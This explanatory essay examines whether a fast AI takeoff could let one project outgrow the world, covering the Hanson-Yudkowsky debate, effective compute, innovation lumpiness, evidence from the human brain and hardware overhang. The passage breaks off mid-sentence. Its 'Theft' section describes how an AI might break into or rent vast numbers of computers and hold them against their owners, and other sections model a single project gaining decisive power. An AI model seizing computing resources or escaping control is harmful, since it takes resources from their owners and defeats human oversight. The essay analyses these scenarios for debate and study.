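# Does a fast AI takeoff require one project to out-innovate the whole world? Hardware, architecture and the sources of software progress

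## Fast takeoff, a single project and the sources of software progress

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human level to far beyond human ability within days to months. Some writers expect it to happen inside a single project, that is, one organisation or team and the AI systems it runs. The project would start with a small share of the world's resources, use its AI to improve its own software, repeat the process with the better AI, and end up stronger than the rest of the world. This is called a local intelligence explosion, or "foom". Whether it could happen depends on whether a single project can improve its software so much faster than everyone else that it overtakes them all. The economist Robin Hanson doubts it, since such a project would have to out-innovate the whole world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it quite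 possible. Much of their disagreement is about where better software comes from.

### How fast, and how widely shared

People often conflate how quickly AI improves once AI systems do much of the research with whether the gain stays inside one project (local) or reaches everybody (global). All four combinations of fast or slow and local or global make sense, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) has material for an example of each.

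| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Early humans pulled away from chimpanzees over millions of years, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. | China's economy grew at about 8 percent a year against Australia's 3 percent, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. |
| **Fast** | An AI project with a seven-day lead improves so steeply that the seven days become a gulf. | A great many AIs sell one another code and ideas, so all of them surge and none gets far ahead. |

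Speed has two ingredients: how much further improvement each round of improvement makes possible, and how long a round takes. Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile gave rise, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. Had the prompt neutrons alone produced the same ratio, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a related point about AI. His "generation time" is the time it takes to go once around the loop in which an AI helps to build a better AI, and he argues that growth can shoot towards infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. (Ord doubts that anyone in the field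 expects a literal infinity. Something would stop the process earlier.)

Whether a takeoff is local or global depends mostly on how much projects share. At Yudkowsky's local extreme, there are only a few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and their AIs are so different that an improvement to one is useless to the others. At his global extreme, many projects have similar AIs, an inventor earns more by selling an idea than by hoarding it, and projects that fall behind can catch up cheaply. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local picture, mainly because he expected very large returns from an AI's work on itself. But he came to take the global scenario more seriously, partly because of an argument of Hanson's and partly because open-source chess programs had improved faster when their developers shared code. He also pointed out that a global takeoff need not include human beings, since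 AIs could trade improvements that nobody can install in a human brain.

Takeoff speed does affect whether a single project dominates, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Ord expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64. Yudkowsky gives an extreme case that he calls implausible, in which a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery would give its discoverer everything, since no rival is likely to find it within the same five seconds.

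All of this assumes that the lag holds. If the leader's ideas leak within a week, a monthly doubling leaves the leader only about 1.2 times ahead. So the size of the lead depends on how long the lag is compared with the doubling time.

The term "slow takeoff" can mislead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff by its effect on the economy. His "slow takeoff" means that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, which would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. An economic definition can also miss a fast takeoff in AI capabilities. If AI improved very quickly inside a laboratory before the laboratory released anything, economic statistics would still look normal.

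### Where better software comes from

Software gets better in at least three ways, and programs that read handwritten digits, such as those on a cheque, have benefited from all of them. Yann LeCun and colleagues built an early successful one in 1989. It was a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers.

One way to improve such a program is to wait for cheaper hardware. A bigger network of the same kind, trained on more examples, would have made fewer mistakes, but a 1989 computer would have taken far too long to train it. Once hardware is cheap enough, the program can be improved this way without any new ideas.

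Another way is a new architecture, meaning the overall design of an AI system as distinct from its size, data and detailed settings. A single architectural decision can change what a program can learn. LeCun's network, for example, had a convolutional architecture. It slid the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so it did not have to learn what a curve looks like separately for each part of the image.

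Software progress also comes from many small improvements. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022. He kept its original size but modernised the formula that scores its errors, the procedure that adjusts its numbers, and the techniques that discourage it from memorising its examples. The error rate fell by 60 percent.

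These sources matter to the dispute because they give a lone project very different chances of outpacing everyone else. Cheaper hardware is for sale to everyone, so it tends to help all projects. A rich project can buy more of it, but that advantage comes from money rather than invention. A new architecture offers the best chance of a local explosion, since one team could find it and keep it secret. Small improvements normally favour the rest of the world, because thousands of people will find more of them than one team will. But a single project would have the same advantage if its own AIs could produce small improvements by the thousand.

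The sources are also hard to separate. A new architecture may improve performance only on large computers, in which case the gain is due to both hardware and design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports this pattern for language models, where most of the gains came from a few changes and depended strongly on scale.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

To compare how much each source contributed, researchers mostly use compute, the amount of calculation that hardware performs, as a common unit. They usually count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. They measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in software, by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues count one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same result on a test with half the compute.

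Effective compute combines the two kinds of gain:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date

Suppose a task needed 100 units of compute in the reference year and needs 25 today. Software has contributed a factor of 100 / 25 = 4. If a project now has 10 times as much hardware, its effective compute has grown by a factor of 10 × 4 = 40. It would need 40 times its old hardware to do the same work with the old software.

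Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to count doublings. The total rise, a factor of 40, is about 5.3 doublings. Hardware's factor of 10 accounts for about 3.3 of them, or a bit over 60 percent, and the remaining factor of 4 accounts for two.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made this calculation for real systems. The compute in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. That leaves a factor of 25 for software, or about a fifth of the doublings. They also estimated that the original trend of Moore's law (the regular improvement of computer chips) gives a factor of only 11 from 2012 to 2019, so most of the 300,000-fold "hardware" growth must have come from spending more money to use far more chips for longer, rather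 than from better chips.

The software factor is a little uncertain. Hernandez and Brown's best-known figure is that by 2019 a network could be trained with 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They note that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy about two thirds of the way through its training. If its makers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30.

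Algorithmic progress can mean reaching the same capability with less compute or reaching greater capability with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it both ways, whereas effective compute treats the two as one quantity. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but warns that researchers may find it easier to reduce the compute needed for things AI can already do than to extend what it can do. It keeps the concept because it is useful and because major AI laboratories plan with it.

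A project that cuts the cost of running its AI researcher by a factor of 40 can run 40 copies where it used to run one, but none of the copies is more intelligent. Ord objects that many recent models of an intelligence explosion describe only this kind of gain, which he calls an "efficiency explosion". He still thinks such models are useful as a rough lower bound, since an AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. The slower of the two determines the pace of progress. In this model, a project could make its AIs enormously cheaper to run and still get no explosion, because the tasks they cannot do would hold back progress.

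### From Good's idea to the present dispute

The idea that machines might quickly surpass people goes back at least to Alan Turing's work of 1951, according to Muehlhauser (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, gave it its usual form in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good compared the machine with human beings and did not address what happens if a rival has a similar one. That question became the main subject of a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky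 AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly improves its own tools until it can dominate most industries, and he asked what it would take to believe in such a business plan. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider public with *Superintelligence*, which Oxford Martin School (2014) announced as an inquiry into whether humanity could survive an intelligence explosion. In the scenario Bostrom thought likely, one project takes off alone. By 2026 AI companies were reporting that their own AI sped up their research, so a weak form of Good's loop already exists. Whether it can become an explosion is still in dispute, and the AI developers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided.

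### What to ask of each case

Nobody has seen a fast takeoff. There are, however, many episodes in which minds or software improved a great deal, from the evolution of the human brain to the AI companies of 2026, and they can be compared if one asks the same four things about each:

1. How much did hardware contribute, through better chips or through more money spent on them?
2. How much came from a single design, and did one team find it alone?
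3. How much came from many small steps, and who took them?
4. How long did whoever was ahead stay ahead?

Yudkowsky's view gains support if one design produced most of the progress and its owner kept a long lead. Hanson's gains support if the progress came from hardware that anyone could buy and from small improvements by many contributors, with followers close behind. The evidence will probably be mixed, and even a short lag could matter. A three-month lag is a small gap while AI takes a year to double in capability, but it would be an eightfold gap if capability ever doubled every month.

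## The argument that one project cannot outpace the world

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes how a single AI system might grow more capable. It starts weaker than a person and at some point reaches the "human baseline", the ability of one ordinary adult with today's information and tools. It then reaches the "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement, and it quickly passes the "civilisation baseline", the combined intellectual ability of all humanity at present. Bostrom distinguishes fast takeoffs (minutes to days), moderate ones (months to years) and slow ones (decades to centuries), and thinks a fast or moderate one more likely. He also expects the first project to take off to end up ruling alone, unless the leading projects join forces beforehand. Countries built nuclear weapons and rockets years apart, and if the gaps between AI projects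 were similar, the first could finish its takeoff before the next began.

When Hanson read the book in 2014, he noticed that both baselines are flat, meaning that the rest of the world doesn't improve while the project does. That is a fair approximation for a few weeks of ordinary economic growth, since the world economy then took about fifteen years to double, but a poor one if everyone else also has rapidly improving AI. So Hanson asked what could make one small project so much better at improving software than everyone else combined.

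### Hanson's premises

Hanson could think of no plausible answer. His reasoning comes down to six premises:

1. "Intelligence" is just a name for doing well at many mental tasks, and most of these tasks use many modules, meaning specialised parts of a brain or a program. So there is no single place where one can improve it.
2. A system that innovates well in many fields needs thousands of good modules, and a much better innovator needs much better versions of them. That is more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons could produce. Nor could the project specialise in "learning" as such, because Hanson doubts that there is much useful general theory of learning to find.
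3. Hardware drives most software innovation. Good ideas are usually available already and have to wait until hardware is cheap enough for them.
4. The choice of architecture rarely matters much, compared with other reasonable choices. Getting many details right matters more.
5. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but outsiders benefit from this feedback too. If it is nearly as strong for them, the project gains little ground.
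6. A project can isolate itself so that nobody builds on its improvements, but it then loses the revenue from selling them.

Hanson compares the belief that a lone inventor could create superintelligence to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Having heard that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal, this person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places.

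For his premise about hardware, Hanson relies on data that Katja Grace collected on older computing problems. For his premise about architecture, he relied in 2014 on his nine years as an AI researcher, which had ended twenty years earlier, well before neural networks came to dominate the field. The premise about revenue has a gap, since a company can sell the use of a system without revealing how it works.

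Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints a later version of the case from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson describes a scenario in which a small team finds a big architectural innovation, its AI quickly finds several related ones, and within days to months the AI outdoes the rest of the world at "key tasks of theft or innovation". He gives fifteen reasons to doubt this. About half concern human minds and primate brains, and three more restate or extend the 2014 premises about hardware and architecture.

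Hanson's new claims are mainly about research itself. He denies that the world vastly underfunds research, that most economic progress comes from basic research, that a few geniuses produce most research progress, and that intelligence is vastly more productive in research than in other work. If he is right, an AI that is much cleverer than its rivals will not pull far ahead of them in research. But he states each claim in only a phrase. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites are much weaker than his assertions. Muehlhauser agreed, though he counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of a local explosion.

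### Many modules, few learning methods

If a job spends equal time in each of a hundred modules, making one of them infinitely fast saves only one percent of the time. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), Hanson gives this limit on the gain from improving any one module as his main reason for rejecting a fast takeoff. He thinks intelligence has separate parts, much as the economy has separate industries. Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy.

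The staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, thought a few insights would more plausibly let an AI *learn* quickly how to do many things than directly make it better at all of them. The finished system might be as complicated as Hanson supposes, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced the complexity. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, because we cannot infer from the number of modules in a mind how many of them somebody had to invent. Even the digit-reading network of 1989 learned its pattern detectors from examples.

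In the same conversation, Hanson argued that innovators rarely keep a decisive advantage because others copy them or trade with them. Early humans did gain one over other species, which could do neither, but farming and industry spread. In his view, Europe innovated faster than the rest of the world during the Industrial Revolution, but its innovations spread because it still needed to trade. This example is less reassuring than he suggests, because although no inventor or company took over the world, European states came to rule much of it before others caught up.

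### Lumpiness

A single insight can achieve more when innovation is lumpy, meaning that more of total progress comes from a few large innovations than from many small ones. Hanson thinks a local explosion would need innovation to be far lumpier than it has usually been. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that the most-cited papers in every academic field receive only a small fraction of all citations. He also recalls a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, and this smooths progress further.

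The citation evidence is rather indirect, because citations measure how much attention researchers pay to a paper, while the dispute is about how much an idea improves a machine. An architecture could receive one percent of a field's citations and still account for half of the field's gains in performance.

Hanson accepts that large lumps occur. He counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo as one, though in line with those of the previous seventy years. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* compares its successor, AlphaGo Zero, to a big earthquake. One big earthquake should not much change your estimate of how often they happen, but two in a row would be stronger evidence for changing it. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of a single innovation greatly improving a system's performance could change his mind, as could evidence of important architectural differences between human and primate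 brains. He can also see how brain emulations (computer copies of particular human brains) might bring a sudden gain, because an emulation that almost works is not very useful.

The engineer Eric Drexler, whose proposal Hanson (2019) discusses in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, expects powerful AI to consist of many separate services, such as translation, planning or software testing, often from separate firms. His critics reply that a single system trained to do everything will outperform a collection of parts, as has already happened in computer vision. Hanson answers that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that people have long overestimated how easily firms grow huge.

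A single AI system that could do nearly every kind of mental work might still have come from thousands of small improvements by many teams, rather than from one large innovation. Its owner would be powerful, but rivals who knew of the same improvements could build a similar system.

### Architecture and secrecy

In *Hard Takeoff* and the posts around it, Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in 2008. He wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. He agreed that a brain has many specialised parts, but thought that they work together like an economy, and nobody expects an economy that can make only toasters. Likewise, an AI that could do biology research would need a whole mind to do it, and that mind could learn other jobs. All the modules that Hanson counts might then be part of one project's system.

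He also doubted that AIs could easily trade what they know. If two AIs with identical code see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so they effectively think in different languages. If their architectures also differ, relearning everything from raw examples is easier than translating. This is a good argument about what an AI has learned, but it applies less well to methods. A team that discovers a better way to train a network can describe it in a page, and any rival with a similar system can try it.

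So a lasting lead probably depends on keeping methods secret. Yudkowsky discusses this in his 2013 paper, where he compares local and global explosions. In his most local scenario, an AI begins to improve itself because of a basic algorithmic advance that no other project has. Its makers might keep the advance secret for profit, as hedge funds do with their trading methods, or because it is dangerous, as the physicist Leo Szilard did with nuclear chain reactions. In Yudkowsky's most global scenario, selling a discovery pays better than keeping it secret, but he adds that this holds only while the payment is worth more than what the discoverer could achieve with the secret. An AI that could quickly use a discovery to take control of the world would have no reason to sell it.

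Hanson read this part of the paper in 2014 and said it clarified Yudkowsky's views for him. It confirmed that Yudkowsky thinks one project could grow much faster than the rest mainly because he considers architecture very important. Hanson had not seen architecture matter that much.

Bostrom's case depends less on architecture. He writes the speed of an AI's improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

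Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. After the crossover, optimisation power rises with the system's own ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, improvement is exponential, and if recalcitrance falls, improvement is faster still. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be low at the critical time. For example, one missing insight might hold back an otherwise finished design, or a lot of unused hardware might be available once the software works.

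The formula explains how an AI could improve quickly, but not why only one would. Rival projects also have AIs that contribute to their own improvement, and once the missing insight spreads, those projects face the same recalcitrance. Bostrom's argument for a single winner requires the lag between projects to be long compared with the takeoff. Hanson complained that all software shares the advantages Bostrom lists for digital minds.

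### How fast the project would have to grow

Let *s* be the project's initial share of the world's capacity to get things done. To draw level with the world, it must grow by a factor of 1/*s* relative to the world. If the world is growing meanwhile, the project must match that growth as well:

doublings needed = log₂(1/*s*) + time allowed ÷ world's doubling time

If world capacity doubles every year, a project that starts with 0.1 percent of it must grow by a factor of 2,000 to catch up within a year (1,000 to close the gap, times 2 to match the world's growth). That takes about 11 doublings, or one every 33 days. A project that starts with 20 percent must grow by a factor of 10, which takes about 3.3 doublings, or one every 110 days.

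| Starting share | World doubles every | Time allowed | Doublings needed | Project must double every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | year | 1 year | 11.0 | 33 days |
| 20% | year | 1 year | 3.3 | 110 days |
| 0.1% | year | 1 month | 10.0 | 3 days |
| 20% | year | 1 month | 2.4 | 13 days |
| 0.1% | month | 1 year | 22.0 | 17 days |
| 20% | month | 1 year | 14.3 | 25 days |

(These figures compare the project with the whole world, including the share that the project started with. To match only the other 80 percent, the larger project would need exactly three doublings.)

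So Hanson is right that a project must grow faster than the world to take over by growth, but that does not mean it must produce more than the world from the start. In the first row of the table, the project is still only about 3 percent as large as the world after six months.

But a small project must still invent a great deal. Suppose, for simplicity, that all growth comes from better software, that outsiders share everything they find, and that the project uses their discoveries while hiding its own. The outsiders, with 99.9 percent of the research effort, produce one doubling in the year. The project benefits from this doubling too, but must find ten more by itself with 0.1 percent of the effort. Averaged over the year, each unit of its effort must achieve about 10,000 times as much as a unit of theirs. If the project instead starts with 20 percent of the effort, it must find only 2.3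 doublings by itself, and each unit of its effort must achieve about nine times as much. Hanson's incredulity is much easier to share in the first case than in the second.

The size of the starting share also underlay a disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky in their 2008 debate. Hanson estimated that the AI would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or roughly sixty doublings, within about a week. He was comparing a single AI, much less capable than a person, with a world of billions of people. Yudkowsky thought this figure was wrong. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and then growth of two to six orders of magnitude (about 7 to 20 doublings) before it could build advanced molecular machines. He also said that his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years. Over two years, the project that starts with a 0.1 percent share has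 61 days for each doubling.

The faster the world economy grows, the smaller the multiple of its growth rate that the small project needs. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson himself once predicted that AI would eventually make the world economy double in between a month and a year. If the world doubles every month, the project needs 22 doublings in a year while the world has 12, so it needs less than twice the world's growth rate. If the world doubles only once a year, the project needs eleven times the world's growth rate.

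### A takeoff that everyone shares

A takeoff could be very fast without any one project overtaking the rest. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that before anyone builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version, because it is easier to make. The worse version would already transform the world, so the final step would give its maker only a modest advantage. Christiano expects a continuous and widely distributed acceleration, which he calls a "slow takeoff", though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, puts Christiano's probability for a fast takeoff at about a third.

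This does not weaken Hanson's argument, because he never denied that smarter machines could greatly speed up the whole economy. But his argument is no reason to think a takeoff will be slow or safe.

### A leader that is already large

Hanson aimed his argument at a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and it is much weaker against one with a fifth of them. Whether any real project is that large depends on which resources one counts. A leading AI company has a very small share of the world economy, but it could have a considerable share of the computers and researchers that produce better AI. If such a company first pulled ahead in AI research and then used that lead to gain ground elsewhere, its share of those computers and researchers would be the relevant one at the start. Hanson could still object that gaining ground elsewhere is hard, since an economy needs factories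 and raw materials as well as intelligence.

### A small lead that widens by itself

Hanson's premise about feedback assumes that if the same loop operates inside and outside the project, nobody gains on anybody. This is true of exponential growth, in which everyone doubles in the same time whatever their size. It can fail if growth is faster than exponential. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, considers economies that follow the equation

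Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's initial output and k is a constant. The larger the output, the faster it grows. Let k be 1, and let one economy start at 1 and another at 0.5. The leader is at first twice as large. By t = 0.9 it has reached 10 while the other has reached only 0.91, so the leader is eleven times as large, although both obeyed the same equation.

This does not help a small project if everyone else cooperates. Davidson notes that countries which trade grow as a single large economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if the other three quarters formed a trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to be safe from this. He thinks a lead in AI could raise America's share that far. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the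 United States to about 70 percent. (The 70 percent figure makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio between America and everyone else, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.) A project with 0.1 percent of world output would have no hope of outgrowing a cooperating world, because this kind of growth favours whoever is larger.

Even a country with more than half of world output would have to stop others from copying its technology, and Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* treats this as the most serious obstacle. Rivals can take apart any robot or chip they get hold of, and if a company sells access to its AI, they can train their own models on the output. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. One commenter on the LessWrong copy suggests that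 leaks would be less likely once AIs do all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit.

Davidson also considers a single company, which is closer to Hanson's case. It would first have to gain a monopoly on the best AI, for instance by being the first to automate AI research and buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more machines, buildings and other physical capital than everyone else before a rival caught up. He puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled its stock every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson would bet against such rapid doubling soon after AI reaches human level, when he expects each doubling to take about a year. He later added that rapid doubling becomes more plausible after an explosion in software. Overall,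 he finds a company's success unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

That calculation does not refute Hanson, because it starts with a company that has already outpaced every rival in AI, and Hanson was asking how a company could do that. But Davidson does show what might follow if one did, even for a year.

### Theft

A project can also become stronger by taking what others have, and Hanson includes this in his 2016 version. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2008 that an AI already improving itself slowly might rent or break into a vast number of computers, and that the extra computing power could be enough to start an explosion without any new insight. He observed that hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

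A small project that stole computing power would need to innovate much less. If it began with 0.1 percent of the world's computing power and seized another 1.9 percent, it would have grown twentyfold, or more than four doublings. It would still be far from parity with the rest of the world, which it could reach by theft alone only if it seized about half of the world's computing power.

Hanson answers that the rest of the world also works to protect itself, so the AI would have to be better at stealing than the world is at preventing theft. His comparison with the *combined* world fits theft less well than innovation. Innovators can all use a good idea once it is shared, but defenders often fail to share their precautions, and a thief can choose the worst-protected targets. Keeping stolen computers may be harder than taking them, because their owners can switch them off. The AI would have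 to stay hidden or hold on to the computers against people who wanted them back.

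## The human brain as evidence of a better design

The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and is built on much the same plan. Yet people have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees cannot grasp the number thirty-seven. This gap in ability is the main evidence for the view that a powerful AI architecture is still undiscovered, because it suggests that a moderate change in a mind's design can greatly change what it can do. Hanson accepts that important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would count against his position, but he thinks the gap comes mostly from culture.

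### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky attributes little of the gain in human intelligence to brain size. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if an early hominid such as *Australopithecus* had needed only a bigger brain to become human, it would probably have become human much sooner. Most of the change must therefore have been in how the brain works. Brain size grew fourfold over roughly five million years, which is very little for such a large gain in ability.

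He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking were of little use to the animal, or if more neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink and leave the spare energy to the immune system or some other organ. Hominid brains grew instead. He concludes that better algorithms must have made a bigger brain more worthwhile, and that extra intelligence must still have been worth the energy it used.

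Progress does not seem to have slowed much either. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this comparison is badly oversimplified, but he thinks the fossils would look different if each improvement had been much harder than the last. Evolution relies on random mutations and cannot plan ahead, so if it made steady progress, researchers who can improve their own minds ought to do far better.

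A simplified version of his reasoning shows what it depends on. Let *P* be all the design effort that has gone into a mind so far, and let its intelligence be *P*ᵃ. Evolution supplies effort at a steady rate, so if *a* is 1, intelligence rises in a straight line. A mind that improves itself supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence:

d*P*/d*t* = *P*ᵃ

With *a* = 1, intelligence now grows exponentially. With *a* above 1, it grows faster than exponentially. With *a* = ½, which means strongly diminishing returns, it only rises in a straight line, and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution's curve was linear or a little steeper. But the fossil record offers very few points from which to estimate *a*, and none of them lies above human intelligence. The growth in brain size also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, which suggests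 that a still larger brain has not been worth much lately. (Difficult births may be part of the reason, since a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.)

The human case is weaker evidence for a *local* explosion, because a rival laboratory can copy a method but chimpanzees could not copy human genes. Evolution also found the human design by accumulating many small changes, which is how Hanson expects progress to happen.

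### Hanson's cultural reading

Hanson wrote in 2014 that our mental modules differ only a little from those of other primates, but enough to let us pass on many innovations. In the later list that Muehlhauser reprints, Hanson adds that this difference at first only let humans innovate faster and did not directly make them better at things. He also suspects a threshold effect, in which a small difference between brains could have had huge consequences.

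Such a threshold might work as follows. Suppose every generation discovers one new thing and passes on a fraction *f* of what it knows. Knowledge builds up until each generation loses as much as it discovers, which happens when the total is 1/(1 − *f*). A species that passes on half of its knowledge ends up with two discoveries, one that passes on 90 percent with ten, and one that passes on 99 percent with a hundred. If a species loses nothing, its knowledge grows without limit. The individuals are equally inventive in every case, and only their ability to teach and learn differs.

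People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a common IQ factor. Hanson also argues that we can't infer from this pattern that intelligence is a single thing, which an AI project could improve all at once, because many separate modules would produce the same pattern. For example, if the quality of a hundred modules varies independently from person to person, and each task draws equally on fifty of them, two tasks will typically share 25 modules, and people's scores on them will have a correlation of 0.5.

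Yudkowsky takes the cultural explanation seriously. Any part of our success that came from language and writing did not come from cleverer brains. And if the big gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge at all, an AI cannot repeat it, because it starts with our knowledge. He replies that we may have only just crossed the threshold for accumulating knowledge. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while AIs could copy complete skills from one to another. He points out that the printing press only improved how knowledge was shared, yet the gains that followed it seem larger than those from speech or writing. He grants that the first one percent of sharing might still matter more than all the rest.

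Even if Hanson is right about sharing, a local explosion is possible, because a project could run a million copies of its AI that share everything with one another and nothing with outsiders.

### Telling the two readings apart

Both readings predict that humans would outcompete other apes and that people's test scores would correlate, so neither fact helps to choose between them. They do disagree about some other things:

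| Situation | If brain design matters most | If culture matters most |
|---|---|---|
| People grow up without an inherited culture | They still do much that apes cannot | They do little better than apes |
| Knowledge spreads better while brains stay the same | Modest gains | Large gains |
| People share a culture but differ in ability | Very unequal discoveries | Fairly equal discoveries |
| A new AI design learns from the same material as the old one | Large gains | Modest gains |

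History since the invention of farming favours culture over brain design as the source of human power, because that power has grown enormously while brains have hardly changed. But some evidence from children favours design. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety and the brain's algorithms, discusses it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Children who hear or see no grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created Nicaraguan Sign Language. They needed one another, but no earlier generation had to teach them a grammar.

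Differences between people are harder to interpret. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice as much science as an average person, though his brain was less than twice the size. Hanson denies that a few geniuses produce most research progress, and one example isn't enough to show who is right.

The two explanations are also partly compatible. Yudkowsky imagines an opponent of the cultural view objecting that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra even if a machine transferred skills directly between their brains. If that is true, culture could not have achieved much without a suitable brain, and it makes little sense to ask how much of the Moon landing was due to brains and how much to culture.

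Researchers can run a cleaner test with AI by changing the design while keeping the training data fixed. A large gain would then have to come from the design.

### The cortex as one learning method

Byrnes makes the strongest recent case for an undiscovered design. He argues that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm. It consists of about a hundred million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and it starts with random settings and learns to see, speak and reason. On this account, learning produces the specialised modules that Hanson describes, and evolution only had to find the learning algorithm.

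Byrnes gives two main reasons to think that the method is fairly simple. The human genome is too small to contain detailed instructions for everything a brain does. And people have used the same brain design to handle farming, computers and rocket ships, none of which our ancestors met on the savannah. Someone who wants to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better with a few hours of practice and doesn't need a redesigned brain. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn new jobs in the same way, without a research project for each one.

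In people who are blind from birth, areas of cortex that normally handle vision help with reading Braille. This supports Byrnes's uniform view over the module view, under which cortex that evolution built specially for vision should be of little use for anything else. The brain's method could still be flexible without being simple.

Several readers of Byrnes's post doubted that the brain's method is simple. One suggested that it could combine twenty separate innovations, which would fit easily into the genome, and that the cortex's six layers alone might involve half a dozen. Another quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's techniques. If so, much of the supposedly missing design is already in use. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how the cortex works. He says that dozens of theories contradict one another and that the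 simulations based on them are toy models.

The human brain proves that a physical system can learn as well as a person does, but the ideas AI is missing could still be many, or similar to those developers already use.

### What existing hardware could do

If somebody found a much better design, the computers to run it might already exist. Chips people bought for other purposes could suddenly do far more with the new software, which is called a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky's version of a fast takeoff relies on an overhang, because an AI that had to wait for new chip factories could not improve within days.

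Byrnes estimates how much computing power a brain-like AI would need in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do science as well as von Neumann.) He counts the signals that pass between neurons through their connections, the synapses:

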